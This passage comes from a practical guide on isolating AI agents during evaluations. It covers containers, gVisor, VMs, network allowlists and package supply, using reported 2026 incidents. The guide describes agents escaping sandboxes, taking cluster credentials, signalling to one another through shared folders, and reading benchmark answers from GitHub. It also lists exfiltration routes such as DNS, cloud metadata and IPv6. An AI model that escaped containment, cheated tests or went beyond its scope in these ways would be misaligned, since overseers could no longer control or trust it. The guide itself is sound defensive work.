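From that machine, the agents could collect more credentials. According to Willison, they also used service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) that had more permissions than necessary. They gained administrator access to the whole cluster and credentials that opened OpenAI's store of secrets. An alert that day started the investigation that ended the incident.

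The agents needed previously unknown flaws to get past the mirror, but the final stage depended much more on ordinary security lapses. This is somewhat encouraging for a small team, which can't find every flaw in its software but can install updates and remove unused permissions.

### What carries over to a small team

The four-person group is unlikely to see an attack on this scale, because it has 500 runs rather than tens of thousands and its commercial model has cyber classifiers on. In OpenAI's later tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it used ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (standing instructions). The group would not get all of this benefit, because it calls the model through Inspect with its own prompt.

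The events of May are much closer to the group's situation because they began with missing files in ordinary tasks and required only a shared place to write. Agents in AISI's tests also found and used one another's messages on GitHub, so this behavior is not unique to OpenAI's models.

Suppose the group saves time by giving all its containers the same folder for downloaded packages. Inspect runs several of the five attempts at a task in parallel. One agent fixes the repository and leaves a copy of its work in the shared folder, perhaps only as a backup. The next agent looks through the folder for a package and finds the solution. The group would count two successes when only one agent had solved the task. A connection test would not reveal the problem, because no agent would have used the internet.

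Each of OpenAI's design choices has a likely equivalent in a small team:

| Design choice at OpenAI | Likely equivalent in a small team | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One mirror for many runs | A package cache or proxy that every container uses | Packages installed before the run, or a separate cache for each run |
| One credential for many workloads | The same access token in every container | No token, or one per run that expires when the run ends |
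| Shared storage that agents could write to | A common folder or cloud storage bucket | Read-only access to shared files and a separate output folder for each run |
| A kernel with a publicly known flaw | A rented machine that nobody has updated since setting it up | Updates before each batch |
| Credentials on machines that agents could reach | Cloud account keys on the machine that runs the harness | A separate account with few permissions and no stored keys |

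Separating the runs is the easiest of these measures to test. The group can start two sandboxes, write a file to every location and service the first can reach, and look for that file from inside the second. It should also try creating folders and changing labels in the first, because OpenAI's agents communicated through folder names after the rebuild. The runs are not separate if any of these files or changes are visible from the second sandbox.

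The group should also list every service that the sandbox can contact and what each of those services can contact. At OpenAI, the sandbox's list of permitted connections was short, but it included a server that could reach the whole internet.

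## How strongly must the agent be isolated from the machine it runs on?

A short list of permitted connections protects outsiders only while the agent stays inside its sandbox. On the four-person group's rented machine, an agent that escaped its container would find the harness, the model API key and the transcripts of the other runs. It could also use the machine's own internet connection.

### From a shared kernel to a separate machine

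To open a file, start another program or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

In a plain container, the host's kernel handles the agent's system calls, so anyone who takes over that kernel controls the whole machine, including the harness and every other container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that lists more than 200 weaknesses in the software that containers depend on.

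gVisor is a program that does the work of a kernel. The agent's system calls go to gVisor, which makes a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. As METR explains, an exploit written for the host's kernel hits gVisor's imitation instead. The gVisor process also runs with few permissions on the host, so an agent that found a flaw in gVisor would usually need another flaw to take over the machine.

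An agent that takes over a VM's kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, to reach the host. A microVM works the same way but omits most of the simulated hardware, so it starts faster and leaves less code for an attacker to exploit.

Using a separate machine or cloud account reduces what an escaped agent can find, although it does not make the sandbox any harder to escape. A team can combine this measure with any of the other options.

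| Option | What the agent shares with the harness's machine | What a single flaw exposes | Effort and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running locally | Everything | The harness's files and credentials, without any flaw | No effort; full speed |
| Plain container | The kernel | The whole machine and every other run on it | Little effort; starts in about a second |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but only through gVisor | Usually just a restricted process on the host | One installation and one line of configuration; slower when a task uses many files or processes; a few programs fail |
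| MicroVM | The hardware and the hypervisor | That run's VM, if the flaw is in the VM's kernel; the host, if it is in the hypervisor | Needs a host that can run VMs, which many rented machines can't; starts quickly |
| Full VM | The hardware and the hypervisor | The same as for a microVM, with more hypervisor code to attack | More memory; often takes a minute or so to start; needs its own system image |
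| Separate machine or account | Only the network links and credentials that the team leaves in place | Whatever is on that machine or in that account | A few hours once, plus rent |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not consider an ordinary container a strong boundary on its own. According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside the VM. NVIDIA also recommends virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

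Renting a cloud machine is not enough to meet this standard, even though the machine is usually a VM. The cloud provider's hypervisor protects the provider and its other customers. It doesn't protect the group's harness and API key from the agents, because they are in the same VM as the agents' containers.

### Where Inspect and Hawk place the boundary

Inspect runs outside the sandbox whichever type a team chooses, so the team can move a benchmark from containers to VMs without rewriting the agent.

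Inspect comes with two sandbox types, `docker` and `local`. According to AISI's *Extensions*, `local` runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and evaluators should use it only if the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. On its own, `local` provides no isolation, so the agent could read the API key or rewrite the scorer with an ordinary shell command.

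AISI also publishes plugins for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and Proxmox, which runs VMs. It intends the Proxmox plugin for high-risk evaluations. Kubernetes mainly helps with scale, since its containers share a kernel by default. Marchand and colleagues used two other plugins, one that creates VMs on Amazon's EC2 cloud service and one that runs them on the evaluator's own hardware through Vagrant. The EC2 plugin probably suits a small team best, because the team gets separate VMs without operating a hypervisor.

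METR built Hawk on top of Inspect and added two isolation levels and rules about which sandboxes it will accept. At `standard`, the agent usually gets an ordinary container. At `strict`, Hawk removes the container's privileges and runs it on gVisor or in a microVM. METR advises using `strict` for every evaluation that can run that way, but `standard` is the default unless the installation's operator changes it.

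Hawk rejects `local` at both levels, with no override. At `strict`, it won't start an evaluation if it can't provide the protection the evaluator asked for. A small team should copy this behavior, because a harness that fell back to a plain container without warning would produce results that looked normal. A few lines in the launch script can check the sandbox type and stop the run if it is wrong.

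METR also documents how stronger isolation limits what an agent can run. None of Hawk's hardened options can give the agent a GPU, the type of chip used to train models, so a machine-learning task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating by removing internet access, monitoring more closely or using dedicated machines. Some of Hawk's microVMs can't run a web browser with its usual protections on, because the browser tries to create its own sandbox.

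Speed depends on more than the VM. METR timed a loop that started one program after another in Kata, one of Hawk's microVM systems, on half a processor. The loop started about 35 programs a second when Hawk recorded each start before allowing it, and about 410 when Hawk did not wait for the recording. Both tests used the same kind of VM, so most of the slowdown came from the recording.

### Settings that can undo a container

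In many container escapes, the agent uses access to the host that someone has given the container, rather than a software flaw. Marchand and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. During a CTF, the model found Docker's control interface left open on the evaluation's host and used it to read protected files.

An agent doesn't need to be very capable to escape a misconfigured container. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* tests containment using deliberately misconfigured containers. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, escaped from five of seven, although its prompts included hints.

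These settings matter most:

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| No access to Docker's control socket | Docker takes orders through this socket, so a program that can reach it can start a new container with full access to the host |
| No privileged mode | This mode switches off most of the restrictions that separate a container from its host |
| No host folders and no view of host processes | The agent could read or change them, including files that the host later runs |
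| A non-root user | The administrator account, root, has more ways to attack the kernel |
| Dropped capabilities | Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and most tasks need few or none |
| Limits on memory, processors and processes | One faulty run could otherwise starve the other runs or crash the harness |
| An updated kernel and updated container software | Attackers can look up exploits for old flaws, as OpenAI's agents did with the kernel of the mirror's host |
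| A new container for each run | Nothing that one agent leaves behind can affect the next |

In a Docker Compose file, most of them take one line each:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: your-task-image
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    init: true
    runtime: runsc          # gVisor; install it on the host first
    user: "1000:1000"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
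    cpus: 2
    mem_limit: 4gb
    pids_limit: 512
    network_mode: none
```

The `no-new-privileges` line stops a program from gaining powers it did not start with. The limits are examples, and a large code repository may need more memory. The file has no `volumes` entry, so it mounts neither host folders nor the control socket.

Teams should be careful about copying published examples. SandboxBench includes a sample configuration for a "hardened" container that switches off Docker's default filter on system calls, which makes it weaker in that respect than a container with default settings. Hawk rejects any configuration that does this. SandboxBench's sample files also give a second container access to a host folder, which the benchmark needs to check for escapes but an ordinary evaluation does not.

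Some benchmark tasks won't work with all these restrictions because they were designed for an agent running as root. At `strict`, METR compromises by letting the agent run as root with only six capabilities. A small team can do much the same by restoring only the capabilities that a failing task needs.

Inspect removes each run's containers at the end. But if someone interrupts a batch, containers can remain, along with any program an agent left running. The command `inspect sandbox cleanup docker` removes them.

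### How well models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether an agent can break out of a container when told to. Each container runs inside a VM, and the flag is a file in the VM, outside the container. An agent that reads the flag has escaped the container but is still inside the VM, which is separate from the machine that runs Inspect.

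The benchmark has 18 tasks. Four involve Kubernetes, the software that manages containers, eight involve the software and settings that run a single container, and six involve the Linux kernel. The researchers planted a publicly known weakness in each task. They gave the agents a shell, usually with root privileges in the container, and told them that escape was the goal but not which weakness to look for.

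In the original test, nine models each attempted every task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The best models usually solved tasks that would take a security professional under half an hour, most of which involved bad settings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, and no model solved a task at the two hardest levels. An attempt often cost about a dollar.

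In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once.

They gave the newer models 100 million tokens per run and published the number of failures. If each model had 90 runs, as in the original design, the failures imply the rates in the last four rows here:

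| Model | Tokens per run | Runs in which the agent escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

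The newer models had 40 times the budget, and success rose steadily with budget in the original test, so the table overstates how much the models themselves improved. But 84% may understate Mythos Preview's ability, because the sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of its failed runs, and the researchers attribute such crashes to the agents' own attacks. A small team should therefore treat a sandbox that suddenly stops responding as a possible escape attempt before dismissing it as a glitch.

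GPT-5.2 may have scored low partly because it was unwilling to do the tasks. It initially refused four of the 18, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped trying before its budget ran out. GPT-5, an older model, did much better.

The benchmark can't show how often an agent would escape during ordinary work, because the researchers told the agents to escape and planted a way out. It also provides little evidence about a patched, well-configured container. But keeping a container in that condition is harder than it sounds. While building the benchmark, the researchers, who specialize in this, found that models had escaped by four unintended routes, two of which relied on default login details the researchers had left in the VM.

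Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results support this for capable models, but their benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so it does not measure how much safer a VM is.

### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network whose design had gone through a security review, and AISI planted no route into it.

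AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

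The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents a head start. The range also tests attacks across a network rather than escape from a container or VM.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time AISI tested it on the same range, yet it was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July. The strongest models a small team can now buy are therefore more capable, at least without their classifiers, than a model that has already taken part in a serious break-in.

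Patching protects a sandbox against known flaws, but the strongest models can also find new ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Models could look for flaws in container software and hypervisors in the same way, but it is unclear where those targets would fall on this scale.

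### Choosing a level of isolation

As a rule of thumb, at least one barrier that comparable models have not been shown to break should separate the agent from anything the team can't risk losing. For the strongest models, the team should also assume that this barrier might fail and keep as little as possible behind it.

A misconfigured container doesn't count as a barrier for any model, given what GPT-4o-mini could do. A patched, well-configured container is probably enough for a small or older model. The leading models of 2026 can exploit known flaws at every layer of container software that SandboxEscapeBench covers, so a single missed update could let them escape. These models should run in gVisor or a VM.

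Cyber classifiers make an attack less likely to succeed, but they may not trigger when an agent opens a host folder shared with its container. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such filters unless the team adds them. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap still holds, the best open-weight models of December 2026 are roughly level with Mythos Preview. AISI cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability, but a small team should plan as if they will.

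The task matters too. Besides rewarding break-ins, hacking tasks tend to put attack tools within the agent's reach.

| Model under test | Ordinary tasks, such as coding | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small or older model, clearly weaker than Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 | Container with the settings above, on a machine that holds nothing else of value | A VM for each run |
| Leading commercial model with classifiers on | gVisor or a VM, on a machine in a separate cloud account | A VM for each run, in a separate cloud account, with the harness on another machine |
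| Leading commercial model with classifiers off, or a recent large open-weight model | A VM for each run, in a separate cloud account, with the harness on another machine | Leave this to an organization with security staff |

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. A very large token budget is a reason to move down a row, because SandboxEscapeBench found that agents with more tokens escape more often. A plan to test newer models later with the same set-up is another reason, because those models may be more capable than expected. Even AISI did not expect the Zero Energy result so soon, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

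The advice in the bottom right cell will disappoint some small teams with good ideas for such tests. But AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then needed work by several teams and support from the NCSC before it could resume most evaluation activity. Four people can't do the same in their spare time, but they could design the tasks and ask a better-equipped evaluator to run them.

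The four-person group is testing a leading commercial model, with its classifiers on, on ordinary coding tasks. Its original plan, to use plain containers on a machine in the shared cloud account, falls short of the table's requirements in two ways. The group can fix both on Friday afternoon by opening a new cloud account, renting a new machine there, installing the latest updates and adding gVisor. Each benchmark task has its own Compose file, so the group writes a short script that adds the settings to all 100 files and stops if any file mounts a host folder or uses privileged mode.

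Some tasks may fail under gVisor. The group should run those in a VM, or leave them out and report the omission. It should not run them in a plain container, which gives the least protection, because these tasks behave the most unusually.

The harness would still be on the same machine as the containers, so an agent that broke through gVisor could take the model key or change its own score. To prevent this, the group could use Inspect's EC2 plugin to give each run its own VM and keep the harness on a separate machine. If each VM took a minute to start and ten ran at once, the 500 runs would finish about 50 minutes later, which hardly matters over a weekend. Setting up and paying for the VMs would be the larger burden. For this benchmark, gVisor is a reasonable choice, provided the new account holds nothing else and the group deletes the machine after copying the results.

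## Which network connections should an agent have, and when may it use the live internet?

An agent with internet access can reach other people's systems without escaping its gVisor sandbox. The agent needs no network connection for the four-person group's coding tasks, because the harness makes the model calls and reaches the container through Docker instead of over a network.

Other set-ups need one or two connections. Some agents, such as command-line coding assistants, run inside the sandbox and must contact the model from there. Some tasks require the agent to connect to a database or web server in a second container. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run every cyber evaluation without internet access by default. The only outside connection it permits is to the model's API.

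### Default deny

Default deny blocks every connection except those to destinations on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist. The alternative is to permit everything except a list of bad destinations, which only works if the team can foresee every site an agent might misuse. Omissions are also easier to notice with an allowlist, because a download fails when an entry is missing. A destination missing from the list of bad ones goes unnoticed until an agent uses the gap.

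Something outside the sandbox has to enforce the limits on an agent's network access, because the agent can change whatever is inside. Many common methods don't meet this standard. For example, programs can ignore a setting to send their traffic through a filtering proxy, and an agent with enough privileges can delete firewall rules inside its own container. An instruction in the prompt not to use the internet is worth including, but it doesn't block any connections.

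The line `network_mode: none` in the group's Compose files meets the standard. Docker then gives the container only a network link back to itself, and the agent can't add another from inside. OpenAI's network controls also withstood the agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, presumably because the controls were outside that machine.

A second barrier protects against mistakes in the first. After its July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. In a separate security effort that began in April 2026, it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The group can similarly use the firewall in its cloud account to block all outgoing traffic from the rented machine except calls to the model API. If one of the 100 Compose files switched the network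 on by mistake, this firewall would stop most of the resulting traffic.

Cloud firewalls usually filter by numeric address, but the addresses behind a model API can change. Some developers publish fixed addresses. If the developer doesn't, the group can send the calls through a small proxy on another machine that forwards traffic only to the API.

### Routes that a simple block misses

A team that believes it has switched off the internet has often blocked only ordinary web traffic. Several other routes can remain open.

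Name lookups are easy to overlook, but they can carry data in and out of a sandbox even when every web connection fails. Before a program can contact github.com, it has to get the site's numeric address from a name server, which may forward the lookup to another server run by whoever owns the domain. Each lookup can therefore carry a little data to that server, and the reply can carry a little back. Until 2024, a flaw in Docker let containers on a network marked as internal send lookups to outside servers in some configurations. The safest choice is to give the sandbox no name server. If a task needs names, its name server should return addresses only for the permitted ones and never forward a lookup.

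Many machines have two kinds of internet address, IPv4 and IPv6. Some firewall tools keep separate rules for each, so blocking IPv4 traffic can leave IPv6 open. Few evaluation tasks need IPv6, so the simplest fix is to turn it off in the sandbox.

An agent on a rented cloud machine may also be able to get credentials for the cloud account. Most providers let a machine look up information about itself at a special address, usually 169.254.169.254, and the answers can include temporary credentials. This traffic never touches the internet, so a rule against internet traffic may not cover it. On Amazon's cloud, the standard firewall for rented machines doesn't filter traffic to this service or to Amazon's own name servers, even when the rules appear to deny everything. An agent with account credentials might be able to rewrite the firewall rules. The group should block the address from its containers.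 It should also give the rented machine no permissions in the cloud account, so there are no credentials to fetch.

Containers on the same Docker network can usually contact one another, as can machines on the same private cloud network, so each run needs its own network. Internal dashboards and databases often have no password because people assume only colleagues can reach them, but an agent on the same network can too. If someone runs the evaluation on a laptop at home, the agent may be able to reach the router and the printer. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify one another's identity before they communicate, but a team of four would find it easier to keep nothing else in the new cloud account.

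Suppose five of the group's 100 tasks use a database in a second container. These tasks can't use `network_mode: none`, because the agent has to reach the database. They need a small private network, which the group can add to the settings it already has:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    networks: [task]          # replaces network_mode: none
  database:
    image: your-database-image
    networks: [task]
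networks:
  task:
    internal: true            # no route to the internet
    enable_ipv6: false
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4: isolated
```

The last line needs a recent version of Docker. Without that line, an internal network still has no route to the internet, but its containers can usually reach services on the host machine. The database container should have the same restrictions as the agent's container, since the agent might take it over. Docker's name lookup may not work under gVisor, in which case the group has to give the two containers fixed addresses.

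The hardest route to spot runs through a permitted service that can itself fetch things from the internet. OpenAI's package mirror was one such service, and web caches, link previews and model APIs with built-in search are others. The service fetches whatever the agent requests, but the firewall's log shows only approved connections.

A permitted service can also reveal more than the task requires. Coder Legion's *AI Sandbagging and Sandbox Escapes* describes an AISI experiment in which an agent could reach models only through an internal proxy. The proxy also let the agent list the available models, including more than a thousand that AISI had customized, and the agent used that list to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. The proxy could have forwarded model calls without providing the list. A team's list of permitted services should therefore also state which operations the agent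 needs from each one.

### Supplying software

The most common reason to give an agent a connection is that it may need to install software. A team can supply software in four ways:

| Method | What it costs | What it exposes during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Software built into the image | Time to build and store the images; the agent can't add anything the team did not foresee | Nothing, since there is no connection |
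| Frozen, read-only package snapshot | Time to collect the packages and everything they depend on; disk space | Only the packages in the snapshot |
| Live mirror | A server to run, update and watch | A server connected to both the sandbox and the internet, and often to other runs |
| Direct access to a public registry | Almost nothing | Everything that anyone has published there, and possibly a way for the agent to publish |

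The image is the template from which Docker creates each container. Building software into it still requires the internet, but the downloads happen when no agent is running. This suits the group's benchmark, where the agent's task is to repair code and choosing packages isn't part of the test.

If installing packages is part of what a benchmark measures, a frozen snapshot is usually the better choice. For Python, two commands do most of the work:

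```bash
# Before the batch, with internet access
pip download -r requirements.txt -d packages/

# Inside the sandbox, without it
pip install --no-index --find-links=/packages package-name
```

The option `--no-index` stops `pip` from looking for packages online, but an agent could leave it out, so the group must still rely on the network block. The group should copy the package folder into the image because its launch script rejects any task that mounts a host folder. Giving each container its own copy also keeps agents from using the folder to pass messages between runs.

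The snapshot should also include only project versions from before the bug was fixed. In each of the group's tasks, the agent has to fix a bug in an existing project, and later releases of that project probably contain the fix. An agent that can install the newest release can copy the fix from it. With a live mirror or a public registry, the agent could get that release through an ordinary download, which no firewall rule would block.

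A live mirror offers the widest choice of packages without a direct connection to the registry, but the team has to keep the mirror's software secure. OpenAI, with far more staff, lost control of its mirror twice. A small team that can't avoid one should turn it into a frozen snapshot before the first run by filling it with the packages it needs, then disconnecting it from the internet and making it read-only.

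An agent with direct registry access could publish packages, since anyone can open an account and publish on PyPI, as Claude Mythos 5 did. This risk is easy to miss because most people use registries only to download. For a small team, the preparation time that direct access saves doesn't justify the risk.

### An allowlist that contained the answers

In August 2026, the US testing firm Frontier Security reported that a package allowlist had ruined one of its tests. The firm was using Inspect to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on defensive cybersecurity tasks.

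*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes at length from Frontier's account, *Chinese model Kimi K3 breaks UK AI Safety Institute benchmark evaluations*. The agent examined its network and found that most websites were unreachable but that name lookups for github.com worked. It then downloaded the benchmark's official repository from GitHub and read the solution in it. The agent needed only the everyday commands that programmers use to check a connection and copy a project, which require no hacking skill.

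In an early report on 7 August, The Next Web (2026) wrote that the model had escaped its test environment through outbound internet access that a misconfiguration had left open. Frontier clarified its account the next day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The sandbox had an allowlist meant for package maintenance, which also left GitHub reachable, but it had never had unrestricted internet access. Paganini names PyPI and the package servers of Debian, a version of Linux, as other entries on the list.

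The correction changes what other evaluators should learn from the case. Frontier's sandbox already blocked most of the web, but its allowlist permitted GitHub, where the answers were. Default deny, which Frontier recommends, is the remedy for an open connection, but it would not have helped here unless someone had also questioned why GitHub was on the list.

Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was at fault. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged a leak in the sandbox but argued that Kimi's use of it suggested that its internal guardrails were weaker than other models'. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*).

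AISI is right about the configuration, because Inspect's automatic set-up has no network access and the allowlist must have come from somewhere else. Singer's conclusion about Kimi is harder to support without a comparison with other models in the same sandbox. Claude models have also looked up the answers to a coding test, and Paganini suspects that other models with the same access are finding such shortcuts unnoticed. Neither Paganini nor Ticong mentions an instruction telling Kimi not to use GitHub.

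The same allowlist entry would be even more damaging for the four-person group, whose tasks come from public code projects. If those projects are on GitHub, the fixes are probably there too, in each project's later history. Agents could then look up most of the 100 answers, and the published score would mainly measure whether they did so.

### Why permission by domain name is too coarse

An allowlist usually consists of domain names. Allowing a domain such as github.com gives the agent access to a wide range of material, including software that a task may need, solutions to public benchmarks, and other people's projects. It also lets the agent take many kinds of action, from downloading a file to opening an account and writing to a stranger.

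A firewall generally can't distinguish a download from a posted comment, because web traffic is encrypted and a filter between the sandbox and the internet can usually see the name of the site but not the page or the action. To make that distinction, the team would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic and detailed rules for each site. Blocking only the benchmark's own page wouldn't be enough, because other users may have copied the solutions to their own pages.

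Even with decrypted traffic, it is hard to permit reading while forbidding writing. Allowing GET requests, which normally fetch pages, and blocking POST requests, which normally submit data, still leaves ways to send data out. For example, Willison pointed out on the forum Hacker News in January 2026 that a GET request to docs.google.com can send data to a Google Form without any login. Few people who approve the site for reading would expect that. Willison's general point is that it is hard to write an allowlist that leaves no surprising ways for data to get out.

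The team can solve this by approving files instead of sites. If a task needs one tool from GitHub, someone on the team can download a specific version before the batch, check it and put it in the image. The agent can then use the tool without the sandbox connecting to GitHub.

### The case for the live internet

AISI and Irregular had serious reasons for giving agents internet access. AISI tests models to find the most they can do, so it tries to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker, who can use the whole internet. It also notes that open access was common practice in evaluations of leading models. Irregular accepts that internet access may let models go beyond their containment, but argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity".

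The worry is that tests in a sealed sandbox produce scores that are too low. A real attacker can read documentation, download tools, look up known flaws and search for a company's leaked passwords, and a model that fails in the sandbox might succeed with that help. A developer that trusts the sealed result might then release the model with too few safeguards. On this view, a sealed test can also put the public at risk, though the harm would come later and be harder to see.

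This argument is strong when an evaluation measures the upper limit of a model's hacking ability. It is weak for a benchmark of bug fixing, because decisions about whether a model is safe to release don't depend on whether it could look up the fix.

It also does not excuse the open connection in Irregular's environment, which was a mistake, as OpenAI confirms, and not a choice made for realism.

The live internet can also make a test less informative, because websites change between runs, answers appear online, and agents can come across one another's work. Irregular says that the results of searching for flaws in live internet systems depend on timing, tools and luck, so they are hard to repeat or to compare between models.

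Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that tries to keep the realism without these problems. Irregular hosts real systems itself, including phones, routers and databases, with their normal defenses in place. It controls their network exposure and returns each one to the same starting state before a run. It plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. In one challenge, the agent starts with an app that has no special permissions on a physical phone and has to obtain a file from the phone's downloads folder. In the first tests, models found previously unknown flaws in several real products.

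A small team can't maintain racks of phones, but it can install a real database or web application in a second container and let the agent attack that. Neither setup includes everything an attacker could use, such as employees with public profiles or strangers who might believe a false story. A test that involves deceiving real people would need their consent.

The main parties now agree on more than their public statements suggest. AISI has decided that all internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". It is also building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and hopes these will keep the ranges realistic. Anthropic permits exceptions to its default. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run if the model goes beyond its scope. Irregular defends internet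 access only if it is controlled.

They have not yet settled how often an exception is worth the risk or what counts as adequate control. Irregular's white paper is meant to include standards for internet access, but The Record reports that the company gave no publication date. Until then, Anthropic's condition is the most useful test. For example, a four-person group with nobody on duty on Saturday night can't reliably halt a run then, so it should not give an unattended batch access to the live internet.

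### Between a sealed sandbox and the open web

Some evaluations have good reason to involve websites, such as those measuring how well a model researches a question or fills in a booking form. A team can often run these without giving the agent a general internet connection.

The safest option is to give the agent a copy of the pages it needs, recorded in advance and served from a container with no internet connection. The agent then gets the same pages in every run, which makes the scores easier to compare. But if it submits a form or follows a link that nobody recorded, it gets an error. Simulated sites solve part of this problem but take more work. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

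If the task requires current information, a narrow proxy can fetch it. This is a small service outside the sandbox that accepts only the requests the task needs, such as "today's exchange rate" or "article number 12 from this list". The proxy builds the web request itself, so the agent can't choose the address or add text. A proxy that accepts any web address from the agent gives it general internet access and only adds a log of the requests. Even a narrow proxy connects the sandbox indirectly to the internet, so the team has to keep it simple and updated.

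For tasks that involve sending messages or changing records, the team should use test accounts on services it runs itself. A local mail server can accept every message the agent writes and deliver none of them outside the sandbox. On a private code-hosting server, the agent can open accounts and propose changes without involving a real maintainer. Unless a public service provides a separate test area, test accounts there offer less protection, because other users can still see what the agent posts or receive its messages.

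Finally, a person can approve each action that writes or sends something. Inspect can hold a tool call until someone accepts or rejects it. This works best when the agent has a separate tool for each of these actions, such as sending an email, because the reviewer can then see the recipient and the full text. It works badly for a shell with internet access, because a single command can start a long program and the reviewer would have to understand all of it.

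Approval also takes time and attention. If each of 500 runs needed approval ten times, the four people would have to make 5,000 decisions, and they would probably be approving by habit after the first few hundred. A team that relies on approval should do only a few runs at a time, during working hours, and treat unanswered requests as refused.

Before giving an agent live access, the group should write down what the agent needs online, why a copy isn't enough, which operations it may use, who will monitor it and when the access ends. If nobody can explain why a copy isn't enough, the group should make one. A small team should not give live access for hacking tasks at all, because the agent is told to break into systems and a mistake in the access rules could let it reach a stranger's system.

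### Real targets need their owner's permission

Some teams may want to test an agent against a real system that belongs to someone else, perhaps a company that has offered to help. The owner's authorization distinguishes such a test from a break-in. In the UK, the US and many other countries, deliberately entering a computer system without authorization is a crime, and a research purpose doesn't by itself make it legal.

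The authorization should be in writing because informal conversations leave details open. It should list the exact systems and addresses, the permitted actions, the dates, and what happens to any personal data the agent finds. It should also give a telephone number for each side so that either can stop the test. The person who signs must have the authority to do so. If the system runs on rented infrastructure, the hosting provider may have its own rules about security tests, which the owner can't waive. The organization running the evaluation should see the document rather than rely on a contractor's assurance that everything is in order.

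Permission to test one system doesn't extend to the systems around it. The test-planning chapter of OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), a US Navy guide to cyber testing, includes a section on off-limits systems. A small team should list its own off-limits systems and set the firewall so that the agent can reach only authorized addresses. Human testers who stray onto a neighboring system may recognize the mistake and call the owner, but the agents in the 2026 incidents often found reasons to continue.

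Public websites also have conditions of use, which apply even to people who aren't attacking anything. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in the AISI incident violated its terms of service. Some companies publish standing permission for outsiders to look for flaws in their products, usually with rules about methods and targets. A team that relies on such permission should check whether it covers automated testing.

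A team can avoid most of these problems by installing and testing its own copy of the software. It then doesn't need permission, because it isn't entering anyone else's system. If the agent finds a new flaw, the team should report it privately to the software's maintainers, as Irregular is doing with the flaws found in its benchmark.

### The group's connections

The group can now list every connection for its weekend batch. "Containers" here means the agent's container and, in five of the tasks, the database container.

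| Source | Destination | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
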